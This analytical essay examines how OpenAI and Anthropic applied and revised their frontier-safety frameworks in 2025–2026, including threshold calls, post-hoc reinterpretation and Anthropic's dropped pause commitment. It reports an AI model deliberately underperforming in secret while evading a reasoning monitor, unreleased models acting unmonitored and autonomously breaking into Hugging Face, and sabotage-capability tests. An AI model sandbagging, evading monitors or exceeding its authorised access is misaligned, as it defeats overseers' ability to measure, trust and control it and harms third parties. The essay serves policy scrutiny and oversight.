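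OpenAI has also decided that models fell below Critical. When it released the GPT-5.6 family, it explained that the models could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out full attacks autonomously against hardened targets. Critics challenged this in July, as the next section describes. Later in September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol below Critical too, with better support. Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time on the set of recent flaws where Astra had succeeded 31.5% of the time.

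Astra stayed below Critical in biology, the level that covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction, three of them new, and Astra scored below the line on all four. Its closest result, 0.528 against a line of 0.600, was almost identical to GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI described the lines as preliminary and had set the new ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It was working on the replacement tests before it began testing Astra, and Astra also fell far short on the two tests they replaced, so there is little reason to suspect that the company picked tests it expected the model to fail.

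Two other results make the finding less certain. SecureBio recorded an answer that earned full marks on a test of evading DNA screening, the first it had seen from any model, although its experts doubted that the method would be practical. Testers also told Astra to underperform secretly on a different knowledge test, and a monitor of its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. A low score rules out danger only if the model was trying, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that underperformed in secret. It had no evidence that Astra had done this on the biology tests.

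Anthropic made a comparable call in June 2026. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, although it also found that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true, because a model might make a competent team much faster at producing a known agent and still be unable to help it invent a new one. But the distinction is difficult to test, and the judgment depends heavily on what counts as "novel". If the threshold had been based on how much a model helps dangerous people, rather than on the type of weapon, Anthropic might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

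### Does precaution follow cost?

A suspicious observer could explain most of these calls without looking at any test results. On this hypothesis, developers adopt the precautionary reading when their safeguards are ready and avoid it when the consequence would be a halt. The calls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models line up with it as follows, leaving out Mythos 5:

| Decision | Safeguards at the time | Call | Fits? |
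|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | Ready | Precautionary upgrade | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Ruled out | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ASL-3 | Ready | Stayed at ASL-2 on middling scores | No |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | In preparation since June | High | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | Ready, though disputed | Precautionary High | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Critical in cybersecurity | Not specified | Below | Yes |
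| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, 7 August | Incomplete | "Cannot rule out" | No |
| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, 1 September | Judged sufficient | Critical | Yes |
| Astra, Critical in biology | Still under discussion | Below | Yes |
| Astra, High in AI self-improvement | Required security already in place | Below | Only if there was no doubt |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, Critical in cybersecurity | Carried over from Astra | Critical | Yes |

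Eight of the eleven decisions fit, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers prepare safeguards for the thresholds they expect to reach soon, so an honest company would also tend to have safeguards ready when a model reached a threshold, and to lack them for thresholds that were still far away. Astra's biology scores, for instance, are what a model well below Critical would produce. The most informative decisions are those where the evidence favored one choice and the cost favored another.

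The Astra case of 7 August is the best counterexample. OpenAI admitted doubt about its highest threshold when its safeguards were incomplete, and it lost weeks of work. But the admission followed a public security failure, and OpenAI could choose a response well short of a complete halt. The case would have been a harder test of the hypothesis if the framework had automatically stopped all work on Astra.

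Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't fit the hypothesis, because Anthropic had ASL-3 protections ready and still left the model without them. Cost explains more than readiness does, since even finished protections have running costs, which a company may not want on its cheaper, widely used model. But cost doesn't explain Astra's rating in AI self-improvement. A High rating there would have added almost no cost, because it required only security controls that the model's other ratings already demanded. OpenAI presumably declined it because it thought the evidence was clear.

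The decision not to designate Mythos 5 as crossing CB-2 is what the hypothesis predicts if crossing it would have had heavy consequences. Anthropic has acknowledged that such consequences create an incentive not to designate, but that doesn't show the incentive decided this case.

Cost can influence these decisions even when a company is honest. In the invented figures from the discussion of Opus 4, the possible loss was 20, so safeguards that cost 1 were worth adding once the chance that the model needed them passed 5%. If a precautionary designation instead means a halt that costs 10, the chance has to pass 50%. A company that reasons this way will designate one model on slight evidence and clear another on much stronger evidence, and describe both as findings about capability. The calculation is a reasonable way to decide what to do but a poor way to decide whether a model has crossed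 a line, because an outsider cannot tell whether "below the threshold" means that the model is weak or that stopping would be expensive.

Timing is harder to assess. OpenAI took 25 days to move from doubt to a firm finding on Astra, and it made that finding at the same time as it judged the safeguards good enough. The model ran for about 53 hours to complete the browser and operating system attacks, but experts also had to set up the targets and check the results, and OpenAI did not give the dates of the tests. If the attacks succeeded in the second week of August, the company held back a finding of Critical until the finding no longer required it to stop. If they succeeded at the end of the month, it reported them promptly. A developer could settle this by publishing the dates of each decisive result and of the finding.

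## Have developers reinterpreted their rules after seeing the results?

Outsiders can rarely prove that cost influenced a company's judgment of a model. Critics have found it easier to document a company changing its rules, or its account of what they mean, when a model is about to trigger them. Post-hoc reinterpretation means giving a rule a new meaning after learning the result it applies to. Critics accused Anthropic of something like it over Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI of it over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That July, they asked whether the models that broke into Hugging Face had already reached the Critical level.

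These accusations run together four different acts. Heron, the invented model that scored 63% when the line was 60%, can illustrate them:

- **Clarifying an ambiguous text.** The framework doesn't specify whether a model's score is its best attempt or its average, and the developer announces that it meant the average, which is 58%.
- **Amending before a result.** A year before it trains Heron, the developer decides that the questions are too easy and moves the line to 65%.
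- **Amending after a result.** The developer moves the line to 65% in the week after it learns Heron's score.
- **Reading the evidence generously.** The line stays at 60%, but the developer decides that leaked questions inflated the score and that Heron's real ability is lower.

Heron launches in all four cases, and the developer could be right each time, because the questions may really have been too easy or may have leaked. Anyone can compare an amended text with the original, but a generous reading leaves the text unchanged, so there is nothing to compare. A clarification is the easiest to abuse, because the developer claims that nothing has changed. One way to check is to ask whether somebody who had the old text, but not the result, would have been unsure what the text meant.

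### Why the order of events matters

Scientists face the same problem. Suppose a researcher tests a useless drug on 20 unrelated symptoms and decides afterwards which one to report. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent success. Preregistration guards against this by having her file a dated plan in a public registry before she collects any data, stating her hypothesis, sample and analysis. She may still depart from the plan, but readers can see that she did and trust the result less.

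An AI developer usually hopes to find nothing, so choosing how to read a rule after seeing the results is more likely to make it miss a dangerous model than raise a false alarm. Suppose a rule has four defensible readings, and a dangerous model would cross the line under each of them 80% of the time, independently of the others. A developer that chooses a reading in advance catches the model 80% of the time. If it instead waits for the results and picks whichever reading favours release, it catches the model only when the model crosses the line under all four, which happens 41% of the time. Real readings overlap, so the loss would be smaller in practice. But even an honest developer could make this mistake, since every reading is defensible.

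An amendment made before the developer knows the result deserves more trust, even when it loosens the rule, because the developer can't fit the rule to a result it hasn't seen. An amendment that tightens the rule is much less suspect whenever it is made, since the developer gains little from it.

The comparison with science has limits. A researcher usually has no data until her experiment is under way, but an AI developer tests unfinished versions of a model and already knows how the last model did, so whether a rule was set before the results is a matter of degree. A preregistered plan also covers only one study, while a framework may govern several years of models, and a developer should be able to fix a bad rule even if it discovers the fault late. A researcher who changes her analysis can report the original one alongside it. Similarly, a developer that changes a rule could publish what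 the old rule would have required for the model in question.

### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-2 and ASL-3 straight away and "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the next level would always be in place before a model came near it. When Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had abandoned this promise, because the policy still didn't define ASL-4.

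A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". In October 2024 Anthropic had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards and dropped its requirement to define future levels in advance. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had been more specific, because it also required the company to define "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, before training an ASL-3 model.

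Anthropic had kept part of its 2023 promise. It had ASL-4 thresholds and tested Opus 4 against them before release, although it described those tests in the model's system card and not in the policy. But it had not worked out the ASL-4 safeguards, so if Opus 4 had needed them, the company would have been in roughly the position the promise was supposed to prevent.

Anthropic changed the rule seven months before it released Opus 4, when it could not have had results for the finished model. Researchers are entitled to change a plan before collecting data, so the stronger complaint is that Anthropic recorded the change where few people would look. The main version history did not flag the removal, and readers had to open a marked-up PDF linked from the same page to find it. A comment under the article added that the changelog at the end of version 2.1 also recorded the change, and that Anthropic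 had replaced the old commitment with one to redefine its thresholds on reaching a new level.

Anthropic could also have argued that it had never reached ASL-3, because the activation was "provisional" and the company had not found that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. On the literal wording of 2023, the promise might not yet have been due. Anthropic did not make this argument to Obsolete, and it would have been a weak one. The company's own policy required it to act as though a model had surpassed the threshold whenever it could not show otherwise. Preparing the next level early also matters most when a company can't tell how capable its model is.

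The wording could still cause trouble in other frameworks. Anthropic never settled whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. If a duty begins only when a developer firmly finds that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer that makes only precautionary designations may never have to meet it. A framework can avoid this by stating that a precautionary designation starts every duty attached to the threshold.

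### The security standard, eight days before the release

The timing of Anthropic's other change is harder to defend. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security that ASL-3 requires. When Anthropic announced the Opus 4 protections on 22 May, it listed employees with continuing access to the systems that handle the weights among those the protections were not meant to stop.

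By 14 May, Anthropic already thought ASL-3 likely and had decided to install the safeguards either way. It could hardly have built more than 100 security controls in eight days, so its staff must already have known roughly how those controls compared with the standard. The state of its security was as important a result here as any score from Opus 4, because if the controls fell short, Anthropic would have had to delay the release or admit that it was not complying.

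There is a reasonable case for the narrower standard. The weapons threshold mainly concerns people with basic training, who are unlikely to have help from someone who runs Anthropic's servers. Securing a system against the engineers who operate it is also very difficult, so Anthropic may have promised too much. But it could have corrected the standard when it rewrote the policy in October 2024 or when it revised it again in March 2025. It could also have kept the old standard, released the model, and disclosed the shortfall.

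How much the change mattered depends on how many employees had that kind of access and what other controls applied to them. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard. The timing is damaging even if the company acted in good faith, because a sensible correction made eight days before a release looks the same to them as a change made in order to pass.

The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update its policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. This process does not limit when a change may take effect, whereas the strict framework in the Heron example applied amendments only to models whose training had not begun.

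### "In conjunction with"

OpenAI's first dispute was over three words in a table in its Preparedness Framework. The table describes the risk at each threshold and lists safeguards for it. For High capability in cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection against misalignment in any "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. A model that is good at hacking could also escape the controls meant to contain it.

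OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High, but did not have misalignment safeguards that met this standard. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to mount a severe attack. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, so it concluded that it did not need the safeguards.

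The phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the safeguards column contains no such condition. OpenAI's best argument is that each safeguard exists to deal with the risk beside it, so a model that can't pose the risk doesn't need the safeguard. Cardozo read the duty to get out and look at a railway crossing in the same way, by asking what the duty was for. OpenAI can also point to the column heading, which calls the safeguards "guidelines".

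Two other passages in OpenAI's framework make that reading difficult. The entry on long-range autonomy, which the company had listed as an area for further research, calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked field, regardless of how autonomous the model is. (The entry falls under the heading "Potential response", which gives OpenAI some discretion.) The other passage lists arguments that OpenAI might use to show that a misaligned model could do no harm, including that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. On this evidence, OpenAI should have written the report and made its case about autonomy there, for its Safety Advisory Group to examine.

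It was also uncertain whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The model solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. But OpenAI said the model's performance on simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress through tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

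The company couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also couldn't properly measure the model's long-range autonomy, but assumed the model lacked this capability. If the company had taken the precautionary approach to both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the rules.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly. But the model averaged 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's tests of deliberate sabotage, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI made.

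If the critics were right about the text, OpenAI would have had to build something better than its existing monitoring before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months and saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. But the monitoring reviewed activity only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that it would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

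Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the critics' case five days after the release. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work, and argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported the test results on autonomy.

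The April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives some idea of how the text read to someone with no result in mind. It welcomed the prominence given to misalignment during internal deployment, but complained that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it never specified how much assurance was enough. The text was therefore vague, but more about how good the safeguards had to be than about when they applied. OpenAI cited no earlier statement of its intended meaning and announced that meaning on the day it needed it, which is closer to amending the rule after the result than to clarifying it.

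No regulator has publicly settled the dispute. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and Nolan reported no ruling when she wrote about the dispute again in July. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit its legal duties, with the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation". OpenAI had promised to make the condition about autonomy explicit in a future version of the Preparedness Framework.

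### Had the July models already reached Critical?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They reportedly worked on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, returned to the February dispute. OpenAI had excused GPT-5.3-Codex because it supposedly lacked long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were for a model that plainly had it.

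Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do, and that this was why nobody had been monitoring it. This is a weakness of the February reading, which makes the safeguards depend on an estimate of autonomy that the company had no good way to make. On the critics' reading, a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards. Even that reading might not have covered the July evaluation, because the framework requires the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and a test may not count as one.

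Critics also argued that the models had reached Critical, which would have triggered the framework's halt clause. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one, and Johnston thought a plain reading of the text supported Calvin. Nolan asked OpenAI about this, but the company did not answer the question. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

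The first of the two routes to Critical in cybersecurity requires exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. Johnston acknowledged that this phrase gave OpenAI a way out. It could mean that a model must exploit flaws at every severity level, including those that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the July models had done so. It could also mean only that no severity level is beyond the model's reach in general. Either way, a break-in at one company is weak evidence about "many" systems. The strict reading also predates July 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the Critical threshold as sounding "extremely high" in 2025, before any model was near it.

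The critics have a stronger case under the second route, a new kind of attack on hardened targets, because its wording does not include "all severity levels" or "many." The models had acted without guidance, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. It is still unclear whether the attack was novel and whether the target was hardened. OpenAI's definition of High refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its definition of Critical to "hardened" ones, but the table does not explain the difference.

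The break-in was a reason to re-examine OpenAI's recent finding that the GPT-5.6 family fell below Critical. The framework would have allowed a re-examination. It covers agents used only internally if they are a substantial advance, and the Safety Advisory Group can order a deeper study of any model that may be close to Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", which implies that it had designated neither of the July models at that level.

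In the same announcement, OpenAI paraphrases the threshold and leaves out "all severity levels." It describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Summaries for general readers leave things out, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI had changed its interpretation. But the omitted phrase was the one that could have kept the July models below the threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied it in July and dropped it in September.

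Based on the published evidence, OpenAI could have applied a consistent standard and still treated the models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than Astra on Irregular's challenges. Much less is public about the unreleased model, which was stronger than Sol. The practical stakes were also smaller than the wording suggests, since OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident anyway. It avoided a formal finding, which would have triggered the halt clause several weeks before the same question came up with Astra.

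### The rewrite

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing its doubts about Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that the company thought the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The day before, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, had covered a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains.

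OpenAI missed its own deadline to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it judged Astra Critical under the April 2025 text and didn't use the planned rewrite to avoid the old threshold.

OpenAI has since published several related documents, and none of them is the promised rewrite:

- On 16 September it issued a framework for disclosing cases of misalignment, under which researchers report incidents to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes it along with six incidents that the company had not previously made public.
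- On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".
- OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, including a revised specification of how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.
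- On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry without mentioning a rewritten framework of its own.

Some of OpenAI's working rules have become stricter than its published ones. Since August it has required new monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. A company can tighten its working rules, and later loosen them, without amending its published framework.

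OpenAI will know how Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra scored whenever it publishes the new framework. If it raises the Critical threshold so that these models fall below it, it will have changed the rule after seeing the results, however good its reasons. It could reduce much of the suspicion by classifying its existing models under both the old text and the new one. Completing the safeguards for Critical models, which the 2025 text left unwritten, would raise less suspicion because it would leave the threshold unchanged.

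OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would leave less room for argument about wording than a phrase like "all severity levels" does. OpenAI suggests basing shared thresholds mainly on perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text. But perplexity measures general ability, much as Magic's coding benchmark did, and OpenAI expects that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

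The table leaves out Anthropic's February 2026 removal of its commitment to pause because that amendment is larger than any of these and raises different questions.

| Episode | What the developer knew at the time | What changed | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to define ASL-4, October 2024 | No results for the finished Opus 4 | Anthropic dropped the duty to define levels in advance | Amendment before the result, poorly publicised |
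| ASL-3 security, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 was likely, and the controls were largely built | Anthropic narrowed the standard | Amendment with the result in sight |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity on a precautionary basis, with no robust test of autonomy | OpenAI made the misalignment safeguards conditional on autonomy | Presented as a clarification, closer to an amendment after the result |
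| July 2026 models and Critical | The models had broken into Hugging Face | No change to the text, and no Critical designation | Possibly a generous reading of the evidence |
| Preparedness Framework rewrite, from August 2026 | Astra might be Critical, and later was | Nothing published by the end of November | Cannot be judged until the text appears |

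## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause, and was it right to?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), released on 24 February 2026, drops that commitment. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do, and most of the demanding safeguards have become recommendations to the industry.

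| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, with an escape clause | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 protections | Required when Anthropic cannot rule out the weapons threshold | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Security against theft by states | Implied by ASL-4, which Anthropic never defined in full | Recommended to the industry |
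| Misalignment in models that can automate AI research | Anthropic must make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risk | A "strong argument", recommended to the industry |
| Risk assessment | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones |

Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which in February meant models over its AI research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether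 either situation applies. Because both promises require clear or strong evidence, the company can continue when it is unsure.

The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of nonbinding goals that Anthropic grades itself on. In each Risk Report, the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it thinks the risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must get outside experts to review a report only if it covers highly capable models and the company has cut important information from the public version. The reviewers publish their comments but cannot stop a release.

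Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. According to Anthropic's log, version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, a month before the company judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below it. Version 3.4, from July, revised the threshold for automated research. It also requires Anthropic to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

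### When nobody can show that a model is safe or dangerous

Holden Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He argues that a company will often be unable to tell whether a model is dangerous, and that if its policy requires a ruinous pause in such cases, its staff will come under pressure to find no danger. He also argues that the policy sets staff safety targets they can't reach, and that a pause would do little good while rivals kept going.

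The doubt is the grey zone Karnofsky described in the case of Claude Opus 4. When he worked with METR on the first if-then commitments, he expected evaluations to reveal more than they did. Anthropic had hoped that at each threshold it could take its evidence to governments and competitors and ask them to act too, but with Opus 4 it never had evidence that would convince them. Karnofsky expects the grey zone to last a long time at higher thresholds, and he thinks a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

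This is a good argument against pausing to persuade others, but a weaker one against pausing to avoid a danger that the company can't measure. Anthropic protected Opus 4 to avoid such a danger, on evidence that was no better. It could afford those protections, but it could not afford a pause of several years. The grey zone therefore makes a pause harder to justify mainly because a pause is so expensive.

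Chris Painter of METR supported the new emphasis on public reporting but worried about losing the tripwire. In remarks to *TIME*, reproduced in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. If the risk rose 10% from each Risk Report to the next, no single report would look alarming, but by the ninth, after roughly three years, the risk would have more than doubled. The reports must still address whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations, so a crossing could be announced on a specific date, but Anthropic would not have to stop training. OpenAI's warning about Astra in August gives Painter some support, because a threshold that required a halt led the company to tell the public on a particular day that it had a problem.

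### Targets that staff can reach

Karnofsky argues for softer commitments partly because of what he saw the old ones achieve. He credits the policy with making Claude resistant to jailbreaks in chemistry and biology. This required researchers to build the filters, engineers to run them cheaply, and staff to handle complaints and exemptions. Many had other priorities and some disagreed about the danger, but they cooperated because the goal was published and had the leadership's support.

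The security goal worked less well. Some staff thought ASL-3 required stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. (Under version 2.2, the standard did not cover theft by such employees.) At ASL-4, staff expected to have to keep out state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that within about two years except by pausing or by restricting models so severely that the effect would be the same. The work lost its urgency, and staff seemed to be choosing between long shots and small improvements that might never add up to compliance. He compares it to running five kilometres, where aiming for a personal record makes him faster than aiming for a world record.

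The Roadmap has produced some results. In February, Anthropic set itself a January 2027 deadline for finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It was only moderately confident of success, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic had finished two other goals by 2 April, but these were not very demanding, since one was to launch some research projects and the other to write an internal report. Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them, which Williams and Freund describe as "grading its own homework".

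Mowshowitz doubts that the threat of embarrassment will make a company invest as much as the threat of having to stop, and Karnofsky accepts that the question is open. But besides motivating staff, the old safeguards were the condition for continuing. If nobody can build adequate protection against state-backed thieves within two years, that is a good reason not to give it to a security team as a two-year target, but it doesn't make it safe to train a model worth stealing.

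### What a lone pause achieves

Anthropic's official reason for the change was that the risk to the public depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Karnofsky adds that some rivals would see a pause as an opportunity. He also suggests that the leader in the AI race is the most credible one to propose a draw.

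Whether a lone pause helps depends on how rivals respond. Suppose five companies each pose a 1% risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 5%. If one pauses, its customers and researchers may move to the other four. If that raises the risk from each rival to 1.1%, the total falls to about 4.4%, but if it raises the risk from each to 1.3%, the total rises to about 5.2%. Nobody has measured this effect, and Anthropic offers no estimate of it.

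At the end of November 2026, Anthropic on its own put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as explaining that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help with AI research.

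Karnofsky had predicted that a company which paused alone to raise the alarm would look deluded and help its rivals raise money. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already swung widely. His prediction was also about the political climate in February, and politics had changed since the Hugging Face break-in. The six-week delay was also far shorter than the years-long pause that ASL-4 might have required.

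The delay weakens the claim that Anthropic would never hold back without the old commitment. Mowshowitz wrote in April that Anthropic would release models almost regardless of the safeguards available, and promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic acted on a standard it had only recently adopted, and Amodei promises to extend the delay if he is not satisfied in January. Outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and they will have no published test for judging when the delay should end.

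### The promise that people relied on

Most critics of the rewrite did not argue that Anthropic should pause simply because it had promised to. Mowshowitz thought announcing the change was better than quietly altering the policy before a release. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable but thought people who break promises should answer for it.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so whether it broke a promise depends on what people had reason to believe. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the first policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant only that the text stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never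 move them. The difference would have mattered a great deal to someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic or to press for stricter laws.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3, concedes that in 2023 and 2024 the company's text and many of its staff, himself included, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they were, and he says this deserves criticism. He also recalls that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025. After that, Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy, still calling it a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had not yet decided to change course, and the board approved the rewrite only shortly before publication, but for a year outsiders relied on a promise that the people responsible for it were trying to replace.

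Habryka complains more broadly that a commitment isn't firm if its author can change it at will. Karnofsky replies that the rewrite took a long and difficult year. That shows the promise had some force inside the company, but it gave much less protection to outsiders, who saw the new version only when it took effect.

### Why early promises are hard to keep later

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce now but will not be the best one to follow later, even if nothing unexpected happens. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain. The government can announce that it will never build flood defences there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the money, so it will build the defences. People foresee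 this and build the houses.

A promise to pause has the same structure. The developer gains trust, recruits and influence over other companies early, but has to pause only when a model reaches the threshold. By then it already has those benefits, so pausing seems to bring only losses.

After 2023, Anthropic learned that evaluations often give no clear answer and that the higher safeguards were out of reach. Those are good reasons to change a plan, so time inconsistency explains only part of its change of mind. But the danger of pausing alone was already known. METR's first proposal discussed companies that rush ahead while others slow down, and Karnofsky himself describes the poor prospects for regulation as an old discovery. To the extent that Anthropic dropped the commitment because of this danger, it did what Kydland and Prescott would have predicted.

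Their remedy was to make rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could pass economic policy rules that took effect only after two years, so that whoever changed a rule would gain nothing from it in the short term. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect. If the policy had required a year's notice, Anthropic could still have made the same corrections, but outsiders would have had time to object and the company could not have used the changes for its next model.

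### Would the escape clause have been enough?

A strict promise can also do harm when circumstances change, and an escape clause deals with this by attaching a penalty to breaking it. Suppose a pause would do a developer 30 units of harm if its rivals are careful and 90 if a reckless rival is about to overtake it. If the penalty is only 10 units of embarrassment, the developer will break the promise in both cases, and nobody should believe it. If the penalty is 200, the developer will pause in both cases and let the reckless rival take the lead. If the penalty is 50, it will pause only when its rivals are careful.

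Anthropic already had a clause that let it lower its safeguards in some circumstances. According to Williams and Freund, the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version applied when another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own if its actions would add little to the risk. It also had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

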